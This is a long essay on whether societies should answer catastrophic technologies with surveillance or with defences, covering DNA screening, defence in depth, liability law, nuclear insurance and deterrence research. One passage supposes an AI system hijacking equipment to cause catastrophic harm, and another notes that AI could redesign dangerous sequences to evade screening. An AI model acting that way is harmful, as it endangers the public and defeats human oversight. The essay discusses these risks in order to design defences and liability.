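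The record on such restrictions is mixed. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software, sought guaranteed access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis for protecting Americans when they bank and shop online. But Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that after terrorists began using dynamite, Americans accepted more surveillance by the FBI.

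They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society. Hendrycks and colleagues might fairly object that they propose three points of control (chips, model weights and use) and support other defences too. But the three controls can fail together. Once a dangerous model is free to download, the developer's security can no longer keep it from attackers, and the developer cannot block requests that people run on their own machines. Chip controls would still limit how many people could run a large model. But securing a hospital's computers would make it safer whichever model an attacker used.

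None of these writers says how much damage a society should be willing to accept. Bostrom gives a figure for the devastation of civilization, but his critics give no death toll or dollar loss below which light enforcement would be enough. "Survivable" could mean that a city recovers within a week, or that humanity avoids extinction. Without a figure, nobody can say when a society has enough defences to do without preventive surveillance.

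### The argument from necessity

The case for limiting damage first is also moral. Law and ethics commonly allow a person to use force in self-defence only when it is necessary. If a shopkeeper can protect himself from a looter by lowering a steel shutter, he should not shoot the looter, because the shutter protects him just as well and does much less harm.

The same reasoning applies to governments. If a state can protect people from a virus by cleaning the air, it has a weaker case for recording everyone's conversations to find the person who might release it. Surveillance is even harder to justify than shooting the looter, who is at least attacking the shop. Most of the people the Panopticon would record threaten nobody, so the state cannot say they brought the intrusion on themselves.

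This principle also counts against harsh punishment. In the earlier chemical tank example, a containment wall cut the fine needed for deterrence from $40 million to $4 million. If the wall is cheap and the state does not require it, the extra $36 million is an avoidable burden. The point is stronger when the penalty is prison. Suppose a hospital leaves its computers open to simple attacks, and judges respond with twenty-year sentences for hackers to deter others. If ordinary security would have prevented most of the damage, it is hard to defend such long sentences as necessary for protection.

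Someone who thinks criminals deserve to suffer in proportion to their guilt will find the argument from necessity less persuasive, because on that view a court may punish an offender even if doing so protects nobody. The argument applies only to the part of a sentence that the state adds for deterrence. It also doesn't excuse the hacker, since a person who forgets to lock the door still has a right not to be robbed.

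The defence must also protect people well enough at a reasonable cost, because the principle rules out a more harmful measure only when such an alternative exists. Fitting filters in every building might cost more than surveillance and leave more people in danger. The principle would not settle that case, and the state would have to compare the loss of privacy with the extra cost and risk.

If an attack is a few days away and the state has neglected its defences, coercion may be the only protection left, and the public should not have to die for the government's earlier mistake. But Bostrom wants states to consider building surveillance years before they need it. They could also build defences in those years, so the argument from necessity is strongest against surveillance built that far ahead.

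### What if the defences come too late?

Buterin is hopeful because newer technology often solves the problems that older technology caused. London's air is far cleaner than it was in the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. He stresses that people had to work for these improvements. They also had decades to do it, because neither problem threatened to destroy civilization within a few weeks.

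When he returned to the subject in 2025, Buterin said the most compelling criticism of his programme had come from people who work on AI safety. They told him it would be fine if powerful AI were 50 years away, but that AI might match general human ability within three years and far exceed it three years after that. In that case, society would have to slow down the dangerous technology while it built the defences.

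Buterin's first answer is legal liability. People who use AI to cause damage would have to pay for that damage, and so would the companies that develop the AI or offer it as a service, because many users could not afford to. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it to do catastrophic harm, which would give them a reason to secure it beforehand. But some of those owners would be schools and hospitals that already struggle to pay for security, and liability would not give them the money to improve it.

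If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency, without affecting home computers. Governments would require makers of industrial AI hardware to include a chip that stops the machine unless it receives three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them independent of the military. The same signatures would work for every machine, so no government could exempt its own army.

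He calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years. He thinks the delay could still be very valuable, since a year of emergency effort might achieve as much as a century of complacency. That comparison is a guess, and it depends on governments using the time well.

Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help. Testing a model before its release could let defenders prepare for what it can do. But they think such limits would give defenders only a few months. That may be enough time to repair a known flaw in a browser, but it is unlikely to be enough to replace the old software in a power grid or fit air filters in every school.

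A short restriction is consistent with the argument from necessity, because the less harmful protection is not yet available. The justification weakens as the defences improve, so a government that wants one should be able to say what it is waiting for. Otherwise it could neglect the defences and keep extending the restriction.

Governments have reasons to neglect resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that it needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at organising. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, since the president can act alone and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate supported, such as audit and transparency requirements.

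Markets may not pay for these defences because, as Buterin notes, many defensive projects benefit large numbers of people but have no obvious way to make money. He has designed funding schemes for such projects and wants them to reward useful work that the public seldom notices. For now, the first step of the argument is uncertain in practice, because a defence that engineers know how to build will not lower the harm ceiling until somebody pays for it.

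### Some of the defences are forms of prevention

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend measures they call resilience, including screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. A company that screens orders may refuse to fill one before the customer has done any harm. Bostrom proposes similar checks but regards them as prevention.

Screening also has two of the three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, and it inconveniences honest scientists as well as criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that the inconvenience is slight, and that a legislature could introduce screening in the normal way. Checking a DNA order also reveals much less about a customer than a camera around the customer's neck would. This is a good reason to prefer screening to the Panopticon, but screening is still not a way of limiting damage.

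Suppose 100 people try to order the DNA for a deadly virus, and screening stops 95 of them. The other five can each still do as much damage as they could have done without screening. Air filters would stop none of the 100 from obtaining the virus, but they could reduce the harm from every release, which would lower the most damage any one offender can do.

Screening is still useful, since a society that could survive one outbreak might not survive a hundred. But the claim that society could survive a single failure has to rest on defences that still work after an attacker gets past screening, such as filters, vaccines and secure computers. Anyone who also relies on screening has accepted limited prevention, and needs a way to decide how far it should go.

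## The case for defence together with narrow prevention

Several writers want limited prevention, such as DNA screening, alongside defences that reduce the damage when prevention fails. They see options between watching everyone and watching no one. Some would let computers search a lot of data but show officials very little of it. Others would collect data only where people obtain something dangerous.

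### How an investigator could see one answer and little else

A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it, while a guard who opens the bag also sees the owner's medicines and letters. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the dog as an example of *structured transparency*, which means letting people learn an agreed fact from private information while keeping the rest hidden. The paper credits the term to Eric Drexler.

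In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler describes parts that designers could combine:

- **Redaction** removes names and other identifying details, and restores them only with permission.
- **Rate limits** cap the number of questions that investigators may ask.
- **Query filters** reject questions that are too broad or too intrusive.
- **Automated pattern search** lets AI software examine the full data inside a secure system and report only signs of a specified threat.

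Suppose a plotter orders the genome of a dangerous virus in short pieces from four suppliers, so that no single order looks suspicious. The suppliers send their records to a secure system that no human can browse. Software there detects that pieces ordered through four accounts fit together into the virus's genome. It alerts an investigator to the match but withholds the names on the accounts and all other orders.

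She asks whether one person controls all four accounts. The filter allows the question because it concerns an open case, and the system counts it against her monthly allowance. The answer is yes. A judge and an independent inspector each hold a digital key, and once both agree that the evidence is strong enough, the system gives her one name without showing her what the other customers bought.

Rate limits protect the public better than they protect an unpopular minority. In a country of 50 million people, an agency that could ask about 10,000 people a year would reach only one person in 5,000, but that would be enough to investigate every opposition politician and many journalists. Their safety would depend on the filter and on whoever held the keys.

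Trask and colleagues make clear that a system can control information precisely and still serve a bad purpose. A government could use the same system to search for dissidents while protecting everyone else's privacy. Even Bostrom's Panopticon could hide people's faces until investigators needed to see them. Drexler sets stricter limits on the questions that can be asked, but his software still needs "rich information sources", so somebody must first collect the data.

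### What Nielsen would want proved

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether a surveillance system could leave people at least as free as they are today, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". A beneficial system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic threats while people kept their liberties, many kinds of privacy and the ability to develop most science and technology. He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proof where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

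Designers would therefore have to show both that the system catches catastrophic plots and that officials cannot turn it against the public. They might prove part of this mathematically, for example that a program never releases a name without two keys. But a proof could not establish that the keyholders are honest, that the software uses the right definition of a dangerous act, or that a later government will keep the rules.

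For problems like these, Nielsen suggests outside oversight, competition, and dividing the work among organisations with different motives. Most surveillance agencies have had little of any of these. He finds this encouraging because it means there are obvious improvements nobody has tried.

Nielsen also remarks that companies like Apple seem to have done surprisingly little harm, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the median citizen. One likely reason is that Apple cannot arrest anybody. A system for stopping terrorists would need the backing of the police, so Apple's record is little evidence of how safe that system would be. Nielsen has set a standard for surveillance but has not yet offered a design that meets it.

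### Watching a few points of access

The targeted controls that Bostrom lists for biology need much less data. He suggests vetting laboratory staff, limiting DNA synthesis to a few companies, and licensing amateurs who do genetic engineering at home. Vetting would affect only people who work in certain laboratories or apply to work there. The authorities would monitor the DNA companies, and the companies would check their customers. Most people would never encounter any of these controls.

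DNA synthesis attracts the most attention because so many plots would have to use it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, says in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA. It also reports that the materials for making poliovirus from scratch cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today.

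In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack says that his company and others like it compare each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Firms that skip these steps save money and may win the order, so Gammack wants the government to make the checks compulsory.

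The United States has partly adopted this approach. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* (2026), by Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, explains the rules. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

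*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese news report on new US rules for synthetic DNA, relays a warning from the biologist Kevin Esvelt that somebody could get around the rules by ordering many pieces shorter than 50 units from different suppliers and joining them together. Esvelt still welcomes the rules because they make misuse harder. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage a successful attempt could do.

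### Why two imperfect protections may be enough

Narrow prevention reduces the number of attacks, and defence reduces the harm from each attack that succeeds. Suppose that, without either measure, 100 people would each carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, for an expected toll of 100,000 deaths. If prevention stops 90 per cent of the attempts, the remaining ten attacks kill 10,000 people. If defences such as air filters and vaccines also cut the deaths from each attack by 90 per cent, the toll falls to 1,000, which is 99 per cent lower than with neither measure.

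In general, if there are N attempts that would each do harm H, prevention stops a share p of them, and defence removes a share d of the harm from the rest, then

expected harm = N × (1 − p) × (1 − d) × H.

Prevention alone would have to stop 99 attempts in 100 to get the same result, and defence alone would have to cut the deaths from each attack from 1,000 to 10. Stopping the last few plotters would probably require much more intrusive monitoring than stopping the first 90. With good defences, a government can do without that extra monitoring. Prevention makes defence easier by leaving hospitals and vaccine factories with fewer outbreaks to handle.

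*Defense in depth*, an EA Forum encyclopedia entry, shows that because the terms are multiplied, halving what gets past either protection halves the total harm. Raising prevention from 90 to 95 per cent would therefore help exactly as much as making the same improvement to defences. A society can choose whichever improvement requires less money and less loss of freedom.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, applies similar reasoning to the worst disasters. It distinguishes preventing a catastrophe, responding to it before it becomes global, and surviving it if the response fails. The danger is greatest where all three are weak. Nielsen makes the related point that fire is much easier to live with in a society that has fire-resistant materials, firefighters and fire laws.

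The 90 per cent figure for prevention is generous at present. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets targets for 2030 under which more than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen their orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80 per cent of firms screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order. A plotter who chose a firm at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, but one who knew which firms did not screen would order from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep plotters uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through.

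### When one cause defeats both

The 99 per cent figure assumes that prevention and defence fail independently, so that attacks which get past prevention are no more likely than the others to overcome the defences. This may be untrue. Suppose the defences cut harm by 90 per cent on average because they work perfectly against 90 of the 100 attacks and do nothing against the other ten. If those ten are also the attacks that get past prevention, they kill 10,000 people, ten times as many as if the failures were independent. The defences save nobody, because prevention has already stopped every attack they work against.

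A skilled attacker could produce this result. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles anything in the screening databases. If the redesign also fooled the tests that clinics use, or made an existing vaccine useless, it would defeat both protections. An air filter would still work, because it traps particles whatever their genetic sequence. Defences that work differently from screening are therefore worth more than their average performance suggests.

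Protections can also fail together because of a single event, such as a budget cut or a war. Return to the example in which both normally work and the toll is 1,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that some event disables both, the expected toll becomes

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,990.

A small chance of a shared failure almost doubles the expected deaths. Once each protection works fairly well, making them less likely to fail together may save more lives than improving either one.

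### Would narrow monitoring stay narrow?

Sceptics expect governments to widen any monitoring system once they have it. Bostrom himself thinks that, because data keeps getting easier to collect and use, society could drift towards total surveillance without any great shock, until "just one more turn of the screw" would complete the Panopticon.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the growth of DNA screening from the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, through software that companies adopted voluntarily in the mid-2000s, to potential legal requirements. The new policy adds compulsory checks for federally funded scientists, and NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier in the American market.

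But so far the growth has mostly meant checking more DNA orders more thoroughly. The sceptics mainly fear that officials will use the information for something else, for instance by searching eight years of purchase records in cases unrelated to weapons. The records could help the police trace a released pathogen to its maker. A law could restrict them to that legitimate use, and systems like Drexler's could enforce the restriction with filters, expiry dates and several keys.

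Those safeguards depend on rules that a government can usually relax. Not collecting the data at all is better protection. To turn DNA screening into a Panopticon, a government would have to install cameras and microphones that do not exist. If it already held everyone's messages in a secure system, it would only have to change which queries were allowed. The risk that surveillance will expand is therefore a stronger objection to Drexler's proposal than to controls at points of access.

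Defence may also help keep monitoring narrow. A government has less excuse for emergency powers after an attack that kills a hundred people than after one that kills a million, though it might take them anyway.

### When the ingredients are everywhere

Controls at points of access work only if a weapon requires something scarce, so they would be useless against "easy nukes". But one scarce ingredient can be enough. Nielsen recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that a crude bomb would need little more than plutonium oxide, high explosives and things from a hardware store. Governments can control the plutonium even though anyone can buy the hardware-store items.

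DNA synthesis may not stay scarce in the same way. Benchtop machines already let laboratories make their own DNA. The new American policy requires these machines to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* proposes cryptographic methods that would work even on machines that are offline. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom Wang also quotes, points out that the policy leaves out machines already in use and that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

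Even a control that will eventually fail can give society time to prepare. Bostrom thinks vetting laboratory staff could provide several years to develop something more lasting. If society uses those years to build defences, it may no longer need the control by the time the technique becomes easy.

If the ingredients are common from the start, there is no such delay and no point of access to watch. In the earlier example, all 100 attacks would go ahead. To keep total deaths at 1,000, defences would have to limit each attack to 10 deaths instead of 100. If they could not, Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would be at its strongest.

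## Does punishment work again once damage is limited?

Suppose a hospital starts copying its patient records to another building every night. A careless technician who might wipe the records has no new reason to be careful. A thief who steals the computers can still sell them for the same price. Only a vandal who wants to destroy the records has less reason to try. But the hospital would lose one day's records to any of the three, instead of all of them.

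The backup makes every loss of records less damaging, but it discourages only one of the offenders. People who claim that defences make ordinary punishment sufficient again can easily confuse limiting harm with deterring offenders. Whether a harm ceiling deters people depends on what they want, so its effect differs between those who are careless, those who want money and those who want destruction.

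### A company that cannot pay for the damage

Careless people and firms do not want to cause harm but may do too little to avoid it. Liability is supposed to correct this by making them pay for the harm they cause. It works less well on those who own little, as *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains in detail. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has.

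Suppose a fire at a workshop would do $100,000 of damage to the neighbours. The owner could cut the chance of a fire from 10 per cent to 2 per cent by checking the wiring every evening, which would take time and trouble that he values at $5,000. The checks are worth making, because they reduce the expected damage by $8,000, from $10,000 to $2,000. But if the owner has only $30,000, they reduce his own expected loss by only $2,400, from $3,000 to $600, so he skips them.

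The same problem affects the decision to take up a dangerous activity at all. In one of Shavell's examples, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose no more than its $100 million.

A harm ceiling can bring the damage within the offender's means. Let w be a company's assets, h the harm from an accident and p the chance that a court holds the company liable. To make up for the accidents it escapes paying for, the court must charge it h / p. The company can pay that only if h / p is no more than w, which means

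h ≤ p × w.

If a company is worth $10 billion and courts hold it liable half the time, liability can give it the right incentive only if its worst accident does no more than $5 billion of damage. After a $5 billion accident, a court can double the damages and take the whole $10 billion, so the expected payment of $5 billion equals the harm. After a $20 billion accident, the court would have to charge $40 billion to achieve the same match, but it can take only $10 billion.

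Suppose that defences then reduce the damage from the worst accident from $20 billion to $5 billion. The company still expects to pay $5 billion, so it has no new reason to be careful, but the care it already takes is now enough for the danger it creates. Limiting the damage therefore makes liability adequate for careless companies without making them more careful.

The calculation depends on doubling the damages. Van den Bergh and Visscher note that many countries do not allow courts to award more than the victim's loss. In those countries the company would expect to pay only $2.5 billion for a $5 billion accident. If the ceiling were lowered to $1 billion, the company would still expect to pay only half the loss, or $500 million. A regulator could add a fine, because fines need not match the loss.

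Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that economists should distinguish offenders who cannot pay from offenders who are never caught, since earlier writers often used the same terms for both. The distinction matters here because a harm ceiling helps only with offenders who cannot pay.

Limiting damage may even make offenders more likely to escape punishment. Van den Bergh and Visscher describe "rational apathy", in which victims do not sue because a lawsuit would cost more than they could win. If a chemical leak ruins one farm, the farmer will probably go to court. If a better defence turns the leak into a $100 loss for each of 5,000 households, perhaps nobody will. Letting victims sue as a group reduces this problem, though their lawyers may then settle for a low sum to serve their own interests.

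### What governments can do instead of lowering the ceiling

Governments can also require companies to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. An insurer that can see how careful a company is will charge careless companies more, which gives them a reason to take care, as the threat of a lawsuit would. But if the insurer cannot see this, compulsory insurance can make companies less careful. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover. Without insurance, it might have trained its staff well to protect its $200 million, but with full cover and a premium that doesn't depend on training, it may not bother.

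The state could also keep companies with few assets out of dangerous businesses. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that ought to operate. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only $100,000 because an accident is so unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would shut out a firm that could easily pay the $100,000.

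The state can deter people with much less wealth if it punishes the dangerous act itself, whether or not harm follows. Suppose an act has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1,000 of harm, and the offender gains $50 from it. Shavell calculates that if the state punishes only when harm occurs, the offender needs at least $500 in assets to be deterred, because he would lose them only one time in ten. If the state punishes the act every time, he needs only $50.

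This greatly raises the ceiling that liability can cope with. Return to the company worth $10 billion, and suppose that its carelessness leads to an accident one time in ten. If inspectors discover the carelessness half the time and fine the company on the spot, the right fine for risking a $50 billion accident is

(0.1 × $50 billion) / 0.5 = $10 billion,

which it can just pay. By waiting for the accident, the state could deal properly only with harms up to $5 billion. But few governments would take everything a company owns over an accident that had not happened. Somebody would also have to inspect the company, which is a limited form of monitoring in advance.

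*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives four considerations that decide between liability and safety rules. Limiting the harm directly improves only one of them, the offender's ability to pay. Even when a factory can pay for the damage it might cause, there is still a case for safety rules if officials understand a chemical better than the factory does, or if victims cannot tell which factory poisoned them.

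Governments rarely have to choose between regulation and liability. Regulators misjudge risks, while companies escape some lawsuits and cannot pay the damages in others. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using both is generally best.

### Limiting the payment but not the damage

American law on nuclear accidents limits what the industry must pay without limiting the damage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With 95 reactors, this provides up to $15 billion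 more, and a 5 per cent surcharge brings the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3 billion. If the damage is greater still, Congress decides what further compensation to provide.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports cited in the briefing. Because three reactors released radiation there, a similar accident at one American site would count as three accidents for the shared payments, and the limit would be $47.8 billion. That would leave more than $42 billion for Congress to deal with.

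If an accident at a single reactor does $90 billion of damage, the owner's insurer pays the first $500 million. The owner then pays at most $165.9 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the damage, and can spread the payment over more than six years. The same limit applies to the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away. The insurance is also cheap. The *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, gives an average 2025 premium of about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

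Critics call the arrangement a subsidy that hides the true cost of nuclear power. Supporters say victims can count on being paid, perhaps sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Both can be right, because a fund can compensate victims well and still give a plant's owner little reason to avoid an accident.

The law's record does not show that owners neglect safety. No accident has exhausted the first $500 million layer. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to the largest number of claims, and insurers paid about $71 million. But owners have reasons besides liability to be careful. An accident can destroy a valuable reactor, and the NRC can punish a company that breaks its safety rules. A good safety record under strict regulation is therefore weak evidence of how companies would behave if only liability restrained them.

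When contractors run government nuclear sites, the Department of Energy covers their entire liability to the public, so the threat of paying damages cannot influence them. Congress instead lets the department penalise them for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal charges.

The cap on payment needs to match the ceiling on damage, as new small reactors show. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors, each too small to join the shared fund. The whole plant would carry at most $74 million of insurance, and its total liability would be capped at $560 million. The cap won't matter if the design keeps the worst possible accident below that amount, but if an accident did $5 billion of damage, victims and Congress would be left with nearly nine-tenths of the loss.

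### People who want money

A swindler weighs what he will gain against the punishment he expects. In Shavell's basic model, someone who is indifferent to risk offends if the gain, g, is greater than the expected sanction:

g > p × f.

The harm to other people does not appear in this condition, so a harm ceiling does not discourage him.

Suppose each swindler in a group can make $50,000 from a fraud, and the police catch one in ten. The fine has to exceed $500,000 to deter them, whether each fraud costs the victims $10 million or $100,000. If 20 of them commit the $10 million fraud anyway, they do $200 million of damage. A ceiling of $100,000 on the damage from each fraud wouldn't deter any of them, but it would reduce the total to $2 million.

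A ceiling on damage can even increase the number of offences if the government lowers the penalty to match. In the earlier chemical tank example, the containment wall cut the expected fine from $10 million to $1 million. A firm that could save $2 million by neglecting its tank would have obeyed the law before the wall was built, but will now break it and pay the occasional fine. An economist would count this as an improvement because the firm saves $2 million and does $1 million of damage, though the people downstream who suffer that damage may disagree.

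Some people who want money do care about the harm, because they profit from it. Shavell distinguishes offenders who gain only if the harm happens, like someone throwing a rock to break a window, from those who gain anyway, like a firm that dumps waste in a river to save the cost of hauling it away. An extortionist who locks a hospital's records and demands $1 million is the first kind. If the hospital has a good backup, it can refuse to pay, so the backup removes his profit. Air filters would similarly weaken a threat to release a virus, but they wouldn't discourage a company from cutting corners in its laboratory to save money.

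Moderate penalties also let a state punish worse crimes more severely, which gives Stigler's attacker a reason to stop at the assault. A state cannot do this if it relies on extreme penalties because every offence could be disastrous. Once defences have made most offences less dangerous, it can keep the heaviest sentences for people who try to get round the defences.

### People who want destruction

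Someone who wants to destroy a city gains less from an attack that the city can survive. He may be willing to spend a year preparing and probably go to prison if he can kill 100,000 people, but not if he can only make 50 people ill. This is deterrence by denial, the clearest case of a harm ceiling making people less willing to offend.

How well punishment works on terrorists depends on whether they weigh the consequences. Van den Bergh and Visscher describe how the economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes terrorist sympathisers, active terrorists and suicidal terrorists. In his account, active terrorists respond to incentives. They take greater risks only when a riskier method is more effective, and they give up a method if the police catch too many of its users. Few people volunteer for suicide attacks.

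This gives some support to deterrence by denial, but it also suggests that terrorists will look for another target. If filters make an attack on an office building pointless, they may attack an open-air concert. Defences therefore have to cover the most damaging alternative targets too. They also deter only attackers who know about them and believe they work. Caplan thinks active and suicidal terrorists hold many mistaken beliefs, so some may expect to kill thousands despite the defences. Others may want fame, which an attack can bring even if it kills few people.

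If terrorists do not fear prison, the state can put pressure on the people around them. Van den Bergh and Visscher summarise work by Garoupa, Klick and Parisi, who suggest freezing a group's bank accounts, offering leniency to informers, and even holding the attacker's family or group liable so that its members watch him more closely. Seizing funds and rewarding informers fit within ordinary law enforcement. Punishing relatives is much harder to defend because it harms people who may have known nothing about the plot. It also fails if the family supports the attack. None of these measures works against someone who acts alone and funds the attack himself.

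Van den Bergh and Visscher conclude that prevention is the only real option against attackers who are willing to die. They say it requires measures such as airport security, phone taps, email monitoring and constant surveillance of suspects, and they count the loss of privacy as a further drawback. But they assume that society has to stop the attack. If defences keep the damage low enough, the state can instead tolerate the few attacks that ordinary means fail to stop.

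Limiting the damage does not deter offenders who were undeterrable before. How much harm they still do depends on how many there are, and Bostrom's guess of more than one in a million people is very uncertain. Punishment can still help against those who survive their attacks, because a person in prison cannot easily attack again. This matters more when damage is limited, because someone whose first attack made 50 people ill may well try again, whereas imprisoning someone who had already destroyed civilization would prevent little further harm.

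Most of this reasoning about terrorists is based on theories of what they want rather than counts of the attacks they abandoned. Researchers know much more about how ordinary criminals respond to the police.

### Being caught matters more than the length of the sentence

In theory, people who dislike risk should fear a rare, heavy fine more than a smaller, more likely one with the same average cost. In Shavell's example, a 20 per cent chance of paying $1,000 should deter them more than a 40 per cent chance of paying $500.

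The evidence suggests otherwise. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary review economic research on crime, mainly from the previous twenty years, and find considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to the availability of good legal work, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher sentences. In *Deterrence* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin similarly concludes that police presence consistently deters crime, whether a city hires more officers or redeploys the ones it has. Lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest effect.

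The effect of police on crime is hard to measure because records of police numbers are poor. *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) studies medium and large American cities from 1960 to 2010 and corrects for errors in the recorded number of officers. Such errors make the effect look smaller than it is. For example, if half of the recorded variation in police numbers is random error, a simple comparison will find only about half of the real reduction in crime. The corrected estimates are similar in size to those from studies that use changes in policing that had causes unrelated to crime, which makes it less likely that the result comes from a flaw in one method.

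These studies do not prove that fear of arrest explains the whole effect, because more officers can also reduce crime by locking up people who would otherwise have offended again.

Harsher sentences might add little deterrence. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, points out that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Polinsky and Shavell add that the first years in prison may be the worst, and that offenders may care little about years far in the future. A twenty-year sentence would then be much less than twice as strong a threat as a ten-year one. Even for the death penalty, the National Academy of Sciences found that research could not show whether it increases homicide, reduces it or has no effect.

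A society with good defences can therefore shorten its harshest sentences without losing much deterrence, but it cannot safely stop looking for offenders. Under the formula for fines, the authorities in the tank example could keep the old $40 million fine after the wall was built and cut the chance of punishment from one in four to one in forty. The expected fine would still equal the $1 million harm. But if offenders care mainly about their chance of being caught, many more would take the risk.

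The evidence may apply less well to companies, which have lawyers to tell them the penalties and may pay more attention to the size of a fine. It is also a poor guide to people planning a mass killing, who are much rarer than burglars and may have quite different motives.

### Finding and reaching the offender

No penalty can work unless investigators identify the right person. Polinsky and Shavell show that two kinds of mistake weaken the threat. If courts acquit guilty people, breaking the law becomes less risky. If they convict innocent people, obeying the law becomes less safe. Let a be the chance that a guilty person escapes conviction after the authorities have picked him out, and c the chance that an innocent person in the same position is convicted. Breaking the law then adds only

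(1 − a − c) × p × f

to the expected fine. Suppose the fine is $1 million and the chance of coming to the authorities' attention is one in two. With perfect courts the threat is worth $500,000. If courts wrongly acquit 30 per cent of the guilty and wrongly convict 10 per cent of the innocent, it is worth $300,000.

Technology can make offenders easier to identify. Van den Bergh and Visscher report that authorities found far more oil spills at sea once they began using satellites instead of aircraft in 2007. They also expected tracking devices on ships to help identify the vessel responsible. An engineered virus has no such tracker. Buterin fears that nobody could trace one, and punishment would then be of little use.

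Limiting damage helps investigators in a more basic way, by keeping courts and police working. After Three Mile Island, insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. The insurers paid families' living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The courts closed the last of the lawsuits in 2003, 24 years after the accident. Insurers and courts could not do this after a disaster that killed most of a country's judges and destroyed its records.

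Working courts are not much use if the offender is abroad. A hacker living in a country that refuses to extradite him may face almost no risk of punishment, even if investigators identify him. His own government may have little interest in stopping him if all his victims are foreigners. Van den Bergh and Visscher cite this kind of spillover as a reason for countries to set and enforce some rules jointly. The victims' government can still seize any money he keeps within its reach, or charge him and wait for him to travel.

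Agreements can compensate victims without solving the problem of punishment. The United States belongs to an international convention that helps pay for nuclear accidents. According to the NRC, it would add up to about $57 million for an accident in America, a small addition to the $16 billion from the domestic industry. The convention does not make it easier to arrest a foreign saboteur.

An AI system that causes damage is also hard to punish, because it has no money of its own and nobody knows how to make a prison sentence matter to it. The law has to hold a person or a company responsible instead, most likely the developer or the user. Courts already do something similar when they make employers pay for harm their employees cause. Van den Bergh and Visscher explain that this works when the employer has enough money and can influence the worker, particularly if the employer knows more about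 the precautions than the worker does. Supervising the worker also costs the employer something.

By that reasoning, a developer that runs an AI system on its own computers is a good target for liability. It can test the system, watch for misuse and switch it off, and it probably knows more about the dangers than a school that pays to use it. If the developer is worth $10 billion and courts would hold it liable half the time, the same $5 billion limit applies. Above that limit, even a developer that expects to lose everything will take too little care.

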